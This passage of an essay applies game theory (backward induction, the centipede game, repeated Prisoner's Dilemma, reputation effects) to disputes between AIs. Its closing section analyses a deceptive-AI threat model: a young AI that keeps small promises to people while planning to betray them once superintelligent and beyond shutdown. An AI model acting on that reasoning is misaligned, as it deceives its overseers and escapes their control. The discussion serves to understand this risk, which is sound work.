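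Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, discuss Kalai and Lehrer's example of an endlessly repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player plans either to cooperate forever or to start defecting in a particular round, but will defect for good once anyone has defected. An AI that is sure its partner will start defecting in round 50 does best to start in round 49, if it cares enough about the future. Starting in round 49 is another plan of the same kind, so AIs that give some weight to every such plan always have a grain of truth.

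The equilibrium two AIs reach depends on the beliefs they start with. They cooperate forever if each is confident enough that the other will never defect first, but they soon defect forever if both expect betrayal within a few rounds. In both cases they end up predicting each other correctly.

A grain of truth is much harder to secure when the players consider a wider range of strategies, because each player's best response must be a strategy that the other thought possible. Suppose each player gives some weight to every strategy that a computer program could carry out, and to no others. In general, no program can compute the best response to such broad beliefs, so each player plays a strategy to which the other gave no weight.

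John Nachbar proved in 1997 that this difficulty is widespread. In many repeated games, if both players can learn to predict a similar and sufficiently varied set of strategies, their best responses fall outside that set. Dean Foster and Peyton Young showed in 2001 that in some games, rational players who are unsure of each other's payoffs can't learn to predict each other even approximately, whatever learning method they use.

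Matching pennies, in which one player wants the coins to match and the other wants them to differ, illustrates the problem. If neither player randomizes and each has learned to predict the other with certainty, both will get the outcome they want, which is impossible.

Wyeth and colleagues get around this with a reflective oracle, an idealized device that answers questions about what programs will do, including programs that consult the oracle. A program can query the oracle about whether some program, possibly itself, will output heads with a probability above a given number. The oracle answers yes if the probability is higher, no if it is lower, and may answer at random if the two are equal.

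This random answer prevents a paradox. Imagine a program that asks the oracle whether it is more likely to show heads than tails, then shows tails if the answer is yes and heads if it is no. A definite yes or no would be false. If the oracle says yes half the time, the program shows heads half the time, and neither answer is wrong.

With such an oracle, Wyeth and colleagues construct a set of strategies that includes everything a program can compute as well as the best responses to reasonable beliefs about the set. Players whose beliefs cover the whole set then have a grain of truth, so Kalai and Lehrer's theorem applies. A second result covers players who don't know what game they are in. These players must use Thompson sampling, which means repeatedly drawing a hypothesis at random according to its probability and acting on it for a stretch of time. No program can compute a reflective oracle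 exactly, but a program can approximate one with answers that improve over time, although there is no way to tell how good the answers are at any given point.

However, the players must all consult the same oracle. More than one reflective oracle is possible, and according to Wyeth and colleagues, the oracle selects a consistent set of mutual beliefs that everyone then knows about. It therefore coordinates the players much as a shared convention would. Two AIs that built their own approximations of an oracle separately could not assume that these would agree.

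Successful learning can also lead to outcomes other than Nash equilibrium. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that predict their own actions along with everything else. Such an agent can treat its own choice as evidence about what similar agents will choose. Given a grain of truth, these agents approach what the paper calls a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent responds optimally to its own beliefs, including beliefs about how its choice is correlated with the others' choices. Two identical agents can then cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma, even though mutual cooperation is not a Nash equilibrium. So convergence to Nash equilibrium depends on the agents' decision theory as well as on learning.

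Bernheim, writing before Kalai and Lehrer, doubted that repetition could bring about equilibrium. He argued that if players know they will meet again, the whole series of meetings is one large game, and they still choose their strategies for it without knowing each other's. Kalai and Lehrer's theorem partly answers this objection, because players can learn about each other's strategies for the large game from its early rounds. But the theorem sets no limit on how long the learning takes. Two AIs that can fight only one decisive war will have no later rounds in which to use what they learn from it. They could study other disputes, but those may have involved different AIs and much lower stakes.

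### Choosing among several equilibria

Even players who are certain they will reach an equilibrium need to expect the same one. Dekel asks how players would know which equilibrium is right if game theorists don't. Schelling suggested that players look for focal points, features that make one equilibrium stand out. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives strategy names and players' past experiences as examples, and notes that mainstream game theory has never built such information into its formal models.

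In Chicken, two AIs might both assume that whichever one is already using the computing power will keep it. That AI then insists, the other yields, and they don't fight. But different things may seem obvious to each, as with the local and the tourist in New York. If one AI has been using the computing power and the other's owner paid for it, each may think the other ought to yield.

Talking beforehand may help rivals reach a Nash equilibrium. Bernheim thinks players who have agreed on an equilibrium will probably keep to it, although a player could rationally break the agreement if she expected the other to do so. Dekel is more doubtful about communication in general. He points out that, even under fairly strong assumptions, formal models don't support the informal claim that communication leads players to Nash equilibrium and efficient outcomes.

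Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten wanted to select an equilibrium using only the game's structure. Their book *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games* (1988) uses two main criteria. The first is payoff dominance, which favors one equilibrium over another if every player gets more in it. In the Stag Hunt, the stag equilibrium payoff-dominates the hare equilibrium because each hunter gets 4 instead of 3.

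Risk dominance takes account of what players stand to lose if they are wrong about each other. In a game with two players and two strategies each, it is found by multiplying the losses the two players would each suffer by departing alone from an equilibrium. A hunter who leaves the stag equilibrium loses 4 − 3 = 1, so the product is 1 × 1 = 1. A hunter who leaves the hare equilibrium loses 3 − 0 = 3, so the product is 3 × 3 = 9. The hare equilibrium is risk-dominant because its product is larger.

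This fits with the 75 percent confidence that a hunter needs before she goes for the stag. If she has no idea what the other hunter will do and puts the chance that he goes for the stag at one half, going for the stag is worth an expected 2 and the hare is worth 3. If a hare were worth only 1, she would need to be just over 25 percent sure, and the stag equilibrium would be both payoff-dominant and risk-dominant.

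Harsanyi and Selten gave priority to payoff dominance, so under their 1988 theory both hunters go for the stag. In 1995 Harsanyi proposed a new theory that relied on risk dominance instead, under which both hunt hares. If one flawless maximizer followed the 1988 theory and another the 1995 theory, and each assumed that the other followed the same theory as itself, the first would hunt the stag alone and get 0, while the second would hunt hares and get 3.

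Harsanyi had good reason to want a theory that selects one solution for every game. If all players followed such a theory, and this were common knowledge, they could predict each other by introspection, and Aumann and Brandenburger's condition about conjectures would be easier to meet. Without such a theory, a hunter can't work out from rationality alone whether to go for the stag.

Stalnaker's view that games need no special concept of rationality suggests the opposite. On that view, a hunter should consider what the evidence suggests about her particular partner, and a selection theory matters to her only if her partner is likely to follow it. Bernheim likewise argues that a technique that always picked out a single equilibrium would be a hypothesis about psychology. Dekel quotes Luce and Raiffa, who doubted in 1957 that a unified theory of these games was possible and thought that theorists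 might have to consider the players' personalities.

The two views could be reconciled for AIs. Developers could train many AIs to follow Harsanyi's selection theory, and the AIs could know this about each other. The theory would then predict their behaviour well, and Stalnaker could accept the prediction because there would be evidence for it. But the developers could have chosen another theory without making the AIs any less rational.

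A shared theory wouldn't necessarily prevent fights either. Chicken has two equilibria in which one AI insists and the other yields. Neither payoff-dominates the other, since each AI prefers the one in which it insists. Risk dominance doesn't separate them either. In each, the AI that insists would lose 80 − 50 = 30 by departing, and the AI that yields would lose 20 − 0 = 20, so the product of the losses is 600 in both cases. Harsanyi and Selten's theory also treats players in identical positions alike, so it selects the equilibrium in which each AI insists with probability 0.6. Two AIs that followed the theory perfectly would fight 36 percent of the time. They would do better to let a coin toss that both can see decide who insists. Neither could then gain by departing from the result, they would never fight, and each would expect a payoff of 50 instead of 32.

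## Does backward induction settle conflicts that unfold in steps?

The two AIs in Chicken have so far chosen at the same moment. If one moves first and the other sees the move before replying, we can predict much more from their rationality. Suppose AI A either yields the disputed computing power or insists on it, and AI B then chooses between the same two options, with the same payoffs as before. If A insists, B gets 20 by yielding and 0 by fighting, so B yields. If A yields, B insists, because that gets it 80 instead of 50. A can therefore expect 80 from insisting and 20 from yielding, so it insists, B yields, and they don't fight.

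Game theorists call this method backward induction. It works out the last choice first, then moves back to the start. It suits games of perfect information, in which the players move one at a time and see every earlier move, as in chess. It also rules out empty threats. B wants A to believe that B will insist whatever A does. If A believed this, A would yield, and neither AI could then gain by changing its strategy alone, so the two strategies form a Nash equilibrium. But once A has insisted, B would lose 20 by carrying out the threat, so a rational B would not do it.

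For this argument, A needs to know only B's payoffs and that B is rational. Even that is a lot to rely on when the stakes are high. Rosenthal (1981), in *Games of Perfect Information, Predatory Pricing and the Chain-Store Paradox*, asked people to imagine choosing between taking a sum of money and leaving the decision to an anonymous stranger described as very sensible. The stranger could either leave both of them with nothing or take $1 and give the other person $1 million. A rational stranger who likes money would take the dollar. Yet everyone Rosenthal asked would have accepted some sum below $1 million rather than rely on the stranger.

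### The centipede game

Rosenthal's paper also introduced a longer game, which game theorists now call the centipede game because its diagram has a long body and many legs. Brandenburger (2001), in *The Power of Paradox*, describes it with piles of coins. Ann has two piles, one worth $2 and the other $1. She can take the larger pile and leave Bob the smaller one, or pass both piles to him, in which case an umpire adds $2 to the larger pile. Bob then has the same choice. If he passes too, the umpire adds $2 to the smaller pile, and Ann can take or pass one last time. If she passes again, the umpire adds $2 to the larger pile and Bob gets that pile.

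| Centipede game (Ann's payoff first) | If the player takes | If the player passes |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann's first turn** | 2, 1 | Bob's turn |
| **Bob's turn** | 1, 4 | Ann's second turn |
| **Ann's second turn** | 4, 3 | 3, 6 |

At her second turn, Ann would get $4 by taking and $3 by passing, so she would take. Bob would therefore get $3 by passing and $4 by taking, so he would take. Ann would therefore get $1 by passing at her first turn and $2 by taking, so she takes the $2 and the game ends at once.

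This outcome is inefficient because both would have had more if they had passed until Ann's second turn. Longer games waste more. In a version with 100 turns, Ann would end up with $102 and Bob with $101 if they always passed, but by backward induction Ann still takes $2 at the start. People in laboratory experiments do not play this way. Gradual disarmament by two AIs could have the same structure if both gain from each further step but each would rather break the agreement now than have the other break it next.

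The further back the argument goes, the more the players must know about each other. Ann takes at her second turn because she is rational. Bob takes only if he also knows that she is rational. Ann takes at her first turn only if she knows that Bob is rational and that he knows she is. A game with 100 turns would require about 100 layers of such knowledge, and common knowledge of rationality provides enough layers for a game of any length.

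### Aumann's theorem

Robert Aumann proved in *Backward induction and common knowledge of rationality* (1995) that, in general, if the players' rationality is common knowledge in a game of perfect information, the outcome is the one that backward induction predicts. Apt and Simon's *A tutorial for computer scientists on finite extensive games with perfect information* (2022) states the theorem for finite games without relevant ties, which roughly means that no player has to choose between outcomes worth the same to her. If a fight were worth 20 to B in the two-step version of Chicken, for example, B would have no reason to prefer yielding, and A could not predict what B would do.

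In Aumann's model, each possible state of the world specifies a complete strategy for every player. A player knows her own strategy but may not know which state is the true one. She is rational if, wherever she might have to move, she knows of no other strategy that would give her more from there on. This is a modest standard, since someone who maximizes expected utility never chooses what she knows to be worse. The proof follows the steps of the coin game. Ann's strategy must have her take at her second turn. Bob knows this, so his strategy must have him take. Ann knows that too, so her strategy must also have her take at her first turn. The same reasoning works back to the start of any such game.

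Ann ends the coin game at her first turn, so Bob never moves and Ann never gets a second turn. The theorem still assumes that their plans for those turns are rational. Aumann calls this substantive rationality. Material rationality requires players to choose rationally only at the points that play reaches.

Chicken shows why the difference matters. Suppose B, the AI that moves second, plans to insist whatever A does, and A knows this. A yields and gets 20, and B insists and gets 80, most of the computing power. Both chose rationally at every point they reached, and this can be common knowledge. B's plan to fight if A insisted was irrational, but B never had to act on it. Common knowledge of material rationality therefore does not rule out the empty threat.

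In the centipede game, however, material rationality is enough. *On the Centipede Game* (Aumann 1998) proves this by working out how far play can get if everyone knows that everyone will choose rationally when their turn comes. Ann would take at her second turn, so play cannot go past it. Play cannot reach that turn either, because Bob would have had to pass knowing that Ann would take and leave him with 3 when he could have had 4, which would be irrational. For the same reason, play cannot reach Bob's turn, because Ann would have had to pass knowing that Bob would take and leave her with 1 when she could have had 2. So Ann must take at her first turn.

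### When a layer of knowledge is missing

Brandenburger quotes Aumann as calling common knowledge of rationality an ideal condition "rarely met in practice", ideal in the sense that physicists call a gas ideal. So it matters what happens when players come close to meeting it.

Brandenburger gives an example in which Ann and Bob are both rational and each is certain that the other is. Ann thinks Bob sees an even chance that she would pass at her second turn. Passing would then be worth $4.50 to him, the average of $3 and $6, while taking would be worth only $4. She therefore expects him to pass, so she passes at her first turn, planning to take $4 at her second. This is in effect a bluff, but Bob sees through it and takes the $4 himself, leaving her with $1. The only thing missing is a belief on Ann's part that Bob is certain she is rational.

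Small doubts can also add up over many turns. Rosenthal considers a longer centipede game in which everyone expects a player to make the better of two choices with a probability of 0.5 plus 0.4 times the difference in utility between them, up to a maximum of 1. At the last turn, stopping is better by 1, so everyone expects the last player to stop with probability 0.9. The player before her can then expect 8 from stopping and 7.3 from going on, so the probability that he stops is 0.78. One turn earlier it is about 0.64. The probability of going on keeps rising as the calculation works backwards and reaches 1 before the calculation gets to the first turn, so a 10 percent doubt about the last turn changes the prediction for the first from stopping to going on.

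A player who knows nothing about her rival's rationality can be manipulated. Artemov and Prud'homme (2026), in *Strategic disclosure and epistemic manipulation in extensive games*, study a cautious player who judges each move by its worst possible outcome. In their simplest example, she gets 0 or 2 if she goes left and 1 or 3 if she goes right, depending on her rival's reply. She goes right, and her rival's best reply gives her 3 and the rival 2. But suppose the rival first commits to answering left with the reply that gives her 2, and truthfully tells her so. Left now guarantees her 2 and right only 1, so she goes left. She gets 2 instead of 3, and the rival gets 3 instead of 2.

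If she had known that her rival was rational, she would have expected 2 on the left and 3 on the right from the start, and she would have learned nothing from the announcement. Artemov and Prud'homme prove that when each player has ten moves with two options each, ten such disclosures are enough to bring about any outcome this method can produce, although the game has about a million possible endings.

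### A move that a rational player would not make

These examples show what happens without common knowledge of rationality, on the assumption that such knowledge would lead to backward induction. Other critics reject that assumption. Rabinowicz (2000), in *Backward induction in games*, names Philip Reny, Kenneth Binmore, Cristina Bicchieri, and Philip Pettit and Robert Sugden as the most notable, and reports their claim that the assumptions behind backward induction are implausible or even incoherent. Their objection applies to the coin game as follows.

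1. If rationality is common knowledge, Ann takes the $2 at once.
2. The argument for this depends on what Bob would do if she passed.
3. If she passed, Bob would have seen her make a move that, by the first step, she would not make if rationality were common knowledge.
4. Bob would then have to give up part of what he believed, and he might conclude that Ann is not rational.
5. He was going to take the $4 because a rational Ann would take the coins at her next turn. If he now sees more than a one-in-three chance that she will pass again, he does better to pass.
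6. If Ann expects him to pass, she should pass at her first turn, because she can then take $4 instead of $2.

The argument for taking at once therefore depends on what would happen after a move that is itself evidence against the argument's premise. Rosenthal raised this problem in 1981, when he asked whether a player who has just seen the other depart from every Nash equilibrium should ignore that evidence or consider that the other might act against her own interest again.

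Binmore argued in 1987 that rational players would not necessarily follow backward induction once someone had departed from it, and he later wrote that he believed this claim had become generally accepted. On this view, common knowledge of rationality may be coherent, but Bob can't infer from it why Ann moved as she did, and his best reply depends on the reason.

Reny and Bicchieri went further and argued that common knowledge of rationality no longer holds after such a move. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains their reasoning with a three-turn centipede game. The few layers of knowledge listed earlier are enough for Ann to take at once. If Bob also knows everything Ann knows, he can repeat her reasoning, so he knows that she will take and that he will never have a turn. If he does get one, something he thought he knew was false. He therefore cannot know both that rationality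 is common knowledge and that it is his turn. The extra layer of knowledge undermines the argument it was supposed to strengthen. Reny concluded in 1992 that common knowledge of rationality is consistent only in trivial games, where the backward-induction path passes through every point at which a player might have to move.

Pettit and Sugden challenged the assumption that players will keep believing in each other's rationality. Sugden (1991) develops the point in a survey of rational choice theory, using a centipede game between players A and B. A moves first and can either stop, leaving both players with nothing, or pay £1 so that B receives £10. B can then stop or pay £1 so that A receives £10, which leaves them with £9 each. A can then stop or pay another £1 so that B receives another £10. Backward induction implies that A will stop at the first move, so both players get nothing.

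Sugden argues that stopping is rational for A only if he expects less from paying, so A needs a forecast of how B would respond. If rationality is common knowledge, he cannot make one, because B would have no way to explain why he had paid. Sugden therefore replaces common knowledge with a common belief in rationality that the players keep until something contradicts it. If A pays, B must conclude that A is irrational, or that A thinks she is, or that A thinks she thinks he is. If she concludes that A is irrational, she may also think that he will give away his last £1. She does better to continue if she thinks the chance of this is more than 10 percent, so A's decision to stop is rational only if he expects her estimate to be no higher than that. But the theory's premises are all about rational players, so they don't determine how likely an irrational one is to give his money away.

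*Decision-making and the backward induction argument* tries to defend backward induction with a weaker assumption. The players need not believe they will be rational later, as long as they do not believe they will be irrational. This helps if a surprising move leaves Bob with no opinion about Ann's future rationality, but not if it convinces him that she is irrational.

Aumann replied that the objection is unsound and can be avoided altogether in the centipede game. His 1998 proof uses only the turns that play reaches, not what anyone would do after a move that does not occur. It shows that each possible last turn should have come one turn earlier, which establishes the theorem. But Aumann defines knowledge as absolute certainty that cannot turn out to be false, so the theorem shows only that Ann takes the coins in every situation where the premise holds. It doesn't give Ann the forecast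 that Sugden asked for. To decide whether to pass, she still has to judge how Bob would interpret a pass.

### One question that Aumann and Stalnaker read differently

Halpern's *Substantive Rationality and Backward Induction* describes a round table at a 1998 conference where leading game theorists and philosophers spent two and a half hours on whether common knowledge of substantive rationality implies the backward-induction solution. Aumann stated the theorem that it does, and Robert Stalnaker stated the theorem that it does not. Both theorems were correct, although the two men were apparently using the same definitions.

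A game from Brandenburger's paper shows how this is possible. Ann and Bob always get the same payoff, so they want the same outcome. Ann can stop the game with a payoff of 2 or go on. Bob can then stop with 1 or go on, and finally Ann chooses between 0 and 3. By backward induction, Ann would choose 3 at the end, so Bob should go on. Ann should therefore go on at the start, and both get 3.

Suppose instead that Ann stops at once because she knows that Bob would stop if he had a turn. Substantive rationality requires that Bob would choose rationally if he had a turn, but Aumann and Stalnaker apply this requirement differently. Aumann judges Bob's plan by what Bob knows in the actual situation, in which Ann stops. If rationality is common knowledge there, Bob knows that Ann would choose 3 over 0, so it would be irrational for him to stop with 1. Stalnaker judges the plan by what Bob would believe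 if Ann had gone on. Her move would have surprised him, and he might no longer be sure that she would choose 3 over 0. Stopping with 1 would then be reasonable. Ann knows that he would react this way, so she rationally settles for 2. Both are rational at every point in Stalnaker's sense, and this is common knowledge, yet they miss the outcome that both like best.

Halpern built a model in which both theorems can be proved. It extends Aumann's model with a function that specifies, for each state and each point in the game, what the situation would be if play reached that point. Aumann's result holds if the players' knowledge stays the same at every point, and Stalnaker's holds if it can change. In the discussion quoted earlier, Dekel takes a position similar to Stalnaker's, saying that common knowledge of rationality, suitably defined for games played in steps, does not imply backward induction.

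### What to believe after a surprise

Bayes' rule cannot tell Bob what to think if he was certain that Ann would not pass. The calculation would require him to divide by zero. If he had the slightest doubt, the rule would give an answer, but one that depended on what the doubt was about. Suppose he thought there was one chance in a thousand that Ann was a person who always passes, and was sure that otherwise she would take at once. When she passes, he becomes certain that she always does, so he passes too and expects $6. (A rational Ann who foresees this has a reason to pass as well, and reputations in repeated games can grow in a similar way.)

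Elchanan Ben-Porath studied players who are certain of each other's rationality only at the start. *Backward Induction* (2006) contrasts his model with Aumann's. Aumann assumes true knowledge and rationality at every point, while Ben-Porath assumes belief with probability 1 and makes no assumption about rationality after a surprise. Under Ben-Porath's assumptions, Ann can pass. Suppose she is certain that Bob will pass, so she plans to pass and then take the $4. Bob is certain that she will take at once, because he thinks she expects him to take. He would then get $1 whatever he had planned, so planning to pass doesn't lower the payoff he expects. Both are rational, each is certain that the other is rational, each is certain that the other is certain of this, and so on.

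Brandenburger finds Ann's reasoning suspect because her passing disproves the belief she attributes to Bob, and she should consider how he would react. But Bob could react in a way that makes her forecast correct. Ben-Porath's assumptions allow him, once surprised, to decide that Ann is irrational and will probably pass again, in which case his best choice is to pass.

Recovering backward induction requires restricting what Bob may conclude. Balkenborg and Winter (1997), in *A necessary and sufficient epistemic condition for playing backward induction*, assume only "forward knowledge of rationality". Each player knows that those who move later will be rational, and that they know the same about those who move after them. Nobody has to know anything about earlier moves. In the two-step version of Chicken, A must be rational and know that B is, while B need not know anything about A. Balkenborg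 and Winter prove that this condition is sufficient for backward induction. They also prove that it is the weakest such condition, because any other condition about knowledge and rationality that guarantees backward induction in all games with the same order of moves implies it.

Forward knowledge avoids Reny and Bicchieri's contradiction, because Bob can admit that Ann's first move was irrational and still know that her next one won't be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this confidence as acceptable after one surprise but less so after many. Suppose that Ann and Bob have each passed 49 times in the 100-turn game. Forward knowledge requires Ann to be certain that Bob will take at the last turn, although he has never taken before. If she thought the chance of his passing again was more than one in three, she would do better to pass too.

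Pierpaolo Battigalli and Marciano Siniscalchi let players learn from surprises but restrict how players explain them. In their model, a player strongly believes something if she believes it at the start and keeps believing it as long as the moves made are consistent with it. Bob strongly believes that Ann is rational, so if she passes, he looks for a rational explanation. She may expect him to pass and plan to take the $4 next. Bob therefore takes the money before she can, and Ann, who can work this out, takes the $2 at once. Bob can adopt one of Sugden's three explanations for a surprising move, that the other player is irrational, only if a mistake about what Bob is like would not explain the move.

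The rule also helps Ann and Bob in the game where they want the same thing. If Ann goes on instead of accepting 2, the only rational explanation is that she hopes for 3, so Bob goes on too. Battigalli and Siniscalchi prove that play always follows the backward-induction path if the players are rational, strongly believe that the others are rational, strongly believe that the others reason this way too, and so on.

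Battigalli and Siniscalchi's theorem needs a model that contains every belief a player might hold, since otherwise the explanation Bob is looking for could be missing. Brandenburger and H. Jerome Keisler showed that such completeness has limits. Suppose Ann attributes a particular belief to Bob, namely that she thinks he is wrong about her. If she does think so, the belief she attributes to him is true, so she has no reason to think him mistaken. If she doesn't, that belief is false, so she should think him mistaken. No model can contain this combination of beliefs, so no model can be complete if the players can express everything a mathematician could say about the model. Battigalli and Siniscalchi's model is complete only for a more limited range of beliefs.

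| Source | What the players know or believe about each other | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Backward induction and common knowledge of rationality* | Common knowledge that everyone is rational at every point, judged by what they know at the start | Every player's whole plan follows backward induction |
| Aumann (1998) | Common knowledge that everyone is rational at the points play reaches | Ann takes at once in the centipede game, but other games can end differently |
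| Stalnaker, in Halpern's model | Common knowledge that everyone is rational at every point, judged by what they would believe there | Other outcomes are possible |
| Ben-Porath | Common certainty of rationality at the start only | Other outcomes are possible, even in the centipede game |
| Balkenborg and Winter | Each player knows that later players will be rational and will know the same of those after them | Every player's whole plan follows backward induction |
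| Battigalli and Siniscalchi | Common strong belief in rationality, in a model with every possible belief | Play follows the backward-induction path |

These results are consistent with each other. Where they allow for surprises, much depends on what a player may conclude from a move she was certain would not happen. Rationality requires her to choose what is best given her beliefs, but it does not specify how to replace beliefs that have turned out to be false. A rule for revising them is therefore a further assumption. In an AI, this rule would be part of the decision procedure, and two AIs could maximize expected utility equally well while following different rules.

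In some conflicts the rule makes no difference. When B replies to A in Chicken, it compares payoffs of 20 and 0, whatever it thinks of A's sanity. The rule matters when the best reply depends on what the rival will do later, as in a long disarmament or a gradual escalation.

Rosenthal listed several reasons why a player might depart from backward induction. She may have made a mistake, decided that a full analysis was not worth the effort, or have a different view of what is rational, or the model may not describe the game exactly. A mistake is often a good explanation when the player is a person, but a poor one when the player is an AI that hardly ever makes mistakes and can easily analyse the whole game. If such an AI made a surprising concession, its rival would have reason to suspect that it had misjudged the AI's goals or reasoning, and to change its forecast of the AI's later moves.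 Under forward knowledge of rationality, the rival would instead treat the concession as an accident that is irrelevant to later moves, which is hardest to justify when the players are supposed to be extremely rational.

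## Must cooperation collapse when the end is in sight?

Rivals who deal with each other many times can punish betrayal and reward cooperation. Suppose two AIs play the Prisoner's Dilemma exactly 100 times and see each other's move after every round. As before, each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 4 and the other gets 0.

No punishment can follow round 100, so both AIs defect in that round. Nothing they do in round 99 can change that, so they defect then too, and by backward induction they defect in every round. Each gets 100 in total, although constant cooperation would have given each 300.

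We can reach this result without asking what an AI would believe after a surprising move, which was the weak point of backward induction. If the AIs ever cooperated in a Nash equilibrium of the whole 100-round game, there would be a last round in which at least one of them did. An AI that cooperates in that round could gain 1 by defecting instead, and it would lose nothing later because both were going to defect from then on anyway. So no equilibrium can contain such a round. This argument assumes that each AI correctly predicts the other's strategy, which rationality alone does not guarantee.

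### When nobody knows which round is the last

Now suppose that after every round there may be another. The continuation weight, *w*, is how much a payoff in the next round counts compared with the same payoff now. It combines the chance of a next round with the player's patience.

Suppose both AIs cooperate until one of them defects, and then both defect forever. An AI that defects first gains 1 in that round but loses 2 in every later one. Those later losses total 2(*w* + *w*² + *w*³ + …), or 2*w*/(1 − *w*). Cooperating is a best response if this total is at least 1, so *w* must be at least 1/3. No other strategies can sustain cooperation if *w* is lower. An AI that cooperates loses 1 and gives its partner 3, so it needs its partner to cooperate later in return, and that later cooperation counts for too little if *w* is less than 1/3.

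If the AIs care about later payoffs as much as present ones, a one-in-three chance of another round after each one is therefore enough for them to sustain cooperation. This means they can cooperate in a game that lasts one and a half rounds on average, but not in one that lasts exactly a million rounds.

Constant defection is still an equilibrium, however large *w* is, and there are many others. By the folk theorem, sufficiently patient players can sustain any feasible average payoffs that give each of them more than it could secure on its own. For example, AI B might cooperate in every round while AI A cooperates only in every second one, so that A averages 3.5 and B 1.5. If any departure from this pattern leads to permanent defection, the pattern is an equilibrium when *w* is at least about 0.77. Repetition makes cooperation possible, but the AIs still face a bargaining problem over its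 terms.

Being unsure when the game will end is not always enough to sustain cooperation. If both AIs know that it cannot go beyond round 100, the original argument still applies, starting from round 100. The same happens if they know that *w* will eventually drop below 1/3 and stay there.

The argument also depends on the number of rounds being common knowledge. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* proves that even a very small departure from this assumption allows cooperation, along with almost any other outcome that gives each player at least what it could secure alone. A remote doubt can therefore help players cooperate here, although it kept two allies from cooperating in the electronic mail game.

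### A small chance of tit for tat

The economists Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, kept the known last round but made one player uncertain about the other. Suppose B thinks there is a 1 percent chance that A can only play tit for tat, which means cooperating in the first round and then copying B's previous move. Otherwise A is an ordinary rational player. There are 1,000 rounds to go, and both have cooperated so far.

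If A defects now, it reveals that it is not playing tit for tat. Its rationality then becomes common knowledge, so the usual argument applies to the remaining rounds and both players defect until the end. A gains at most 3 compared with constant mutual defection, by getting 4 instead of 1 in a single round.

B could cooperate until A first defects, and defect from then on. This gets B 2,000 more than mutual defection would if A is playing tit for tat, and loses B at most 1 if A is not. B's expected gain is therefore at least 19, and its equilibrium strategy must do at least as well. If A imitates tit for tat, it never falls more than 4 points behind B, so it can expect to gain at least 15. That is better than 3, so a rational A keeps up the imitation. B can then expect to gain by cooperating, even though A is almost certainly only imitating tit for tat.

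Kreps and colleagues use this reasoning to set an upper limit on the number of rounds in which either player defects. With the payoffs used here and a probability *p* of tit for tat, the limit is 16/*p* + 6, or 1,606 rounds if *p* is 1 percent. It does not depend on the length of the game, so in a game of a million rounds the AIs would cooperate more than 99.8 percent of the time. If we also set aside equilibria that are Pareto-dominated by others, all the defection falls within roughly the last 500 rounds. These limits are generous. In an example where tit for tat is certain, Kreps and colleagues note that their formula still allows defection in the last ten rounds, although it should occur only in the last one.

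The doubt can also be about what the other player knows. Suppose B knows that A is rational, and A is aware that B knows, but B is not sure that A is aware. A still imitates tit for tat, without expecting to fool B, and B acts as if it were fooled in case A has not realized that B knows. Cooperation lasts until near the end as long as A's rationality is not common knowledge.

Not every doubt has this effect. Suppose B suspects only that A might prefer mutual cooperation to exploiting B within a single round, and it is common knowledge that B has the ordinary payoffs. Then both defect throughout. If each suspects this of the other, they can cooperate until the last few rounds, but there are also equilibria in which they don't.

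### A reputation for fighting

Kreps and colleagues had developed their method on a puzzle by Reinhard Selten called the chain-store game. Suppose a chain has shops in 20 towns. In one town after another, a local competitor decides whether to open a shop. If it does, the chain decides whether to share the market or start a ruinous price war.

| Chain-store game, in each town | Chain's payoff | Competitor's payoff |
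|---|---|---|
| **Competitor stays out** | 5 | 1 |
| **Competitor enters, chain shares** | 2 | 2 |
| **Competitor enters, chain fights** | 0 | 0 |

In the last town, the chain has nobody left to deter, so it would share the market, and the competitor enters. By backward induction, all the earlier competitors enter too, and the chain gets a total payoff of 40. If it fought in the first three towns and this scared off everyone else, it would get 85. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the conflict between backward induction and common sense as a paradox, but acknowledges that many game theorists would deny that it is one.

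Now suppose the competitors think there is a 1 percent chance that the chain always fights. The last competitor stays out if it thinks a fight is more likely than not. An ordinary chain has a reason to fight sometimes in the town before, because a fight there might keep the last competitor out. In equilibrium, it fights just often enough that a competitor who sees a fight would think there is a 50 percent chance that the chain always fights. The overall chance of a fight in that town is then twice the chance that the chain always fights, so the competitor there stays out if the chance that it always fights is above 25 percent. This threshold halves with each earlier town. With seven towns left it is 1/128, which is less than 1 percent, so the first 14 competitors stay out.

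In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, both players gained from A's reputation, but here the chain gains at its competitors' expense, although it would almost certainly rather share than fight. An AI that expected to dispute computing power with many rivals, one after another, could also benefit from being taken for a fanatic. Which reputation is worth having depends on what kinds of player the rivals think they might be facing.

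### A promise from a young AI

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* applies the last-round argument to bargains between people and AI. People who could still shut down a young AI might offer to let it grow into a superintelligence if it promises to devote a good part of the universe's resources to a future they would like. Once it was superintelligent, nobody could punish it for breaking its word. It would keep the promise only if it valued promise-keeping for its own sake, and in a form that suited people, which the book's supplement describes as very unlikely. The supplement compares such an AI to the European powers that ceded land to Native Americans by treaty, then drove them off it once the tribes could no longer resist.

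In this bargain, people decide whether to let the AI grow, and then the AI decides whether to keep its promise. Because there are only two steps, the disputes about long games matter little. The reputation result doesn't help much either, because B risked only 1 point for a small chance of gaining 2,000 when it cooperated with A, while people who let the AI grow risk everything at once. The supplement gives the example of a salesman who offers a used car for $8,000. The car is worth $10,000 if it works and nothing if it doesn't, so a buyer who can't tell whether it works should be at least 80 percent sure that the salesman is honest before buying it.

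A good record would not make people much more confident that an AI will keep cooperating. In the early rounds, a rational A behaves exactly as tit for tat would, so B can't learn from A's moves which of the two it is facing. After 900,000 rounds of cooperation in a game of a million, B still puts the chance of tit for tat at 1 percent. An AI that planned to betray people once it was strong enough would have the same reason to keep all its smaller promises until then.

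People might accept worse odds if they were desperate. The supplement describes an AI lab that knows a reckless competitor is two months away from building a superintelligence that would kill everyone. The lab would have little to lose by trusting its own AI. But if the lab would release any AI in that situation, trustworthy or not, the AI gains nothing by being the kind that keeps promises.

### Trade that might never end

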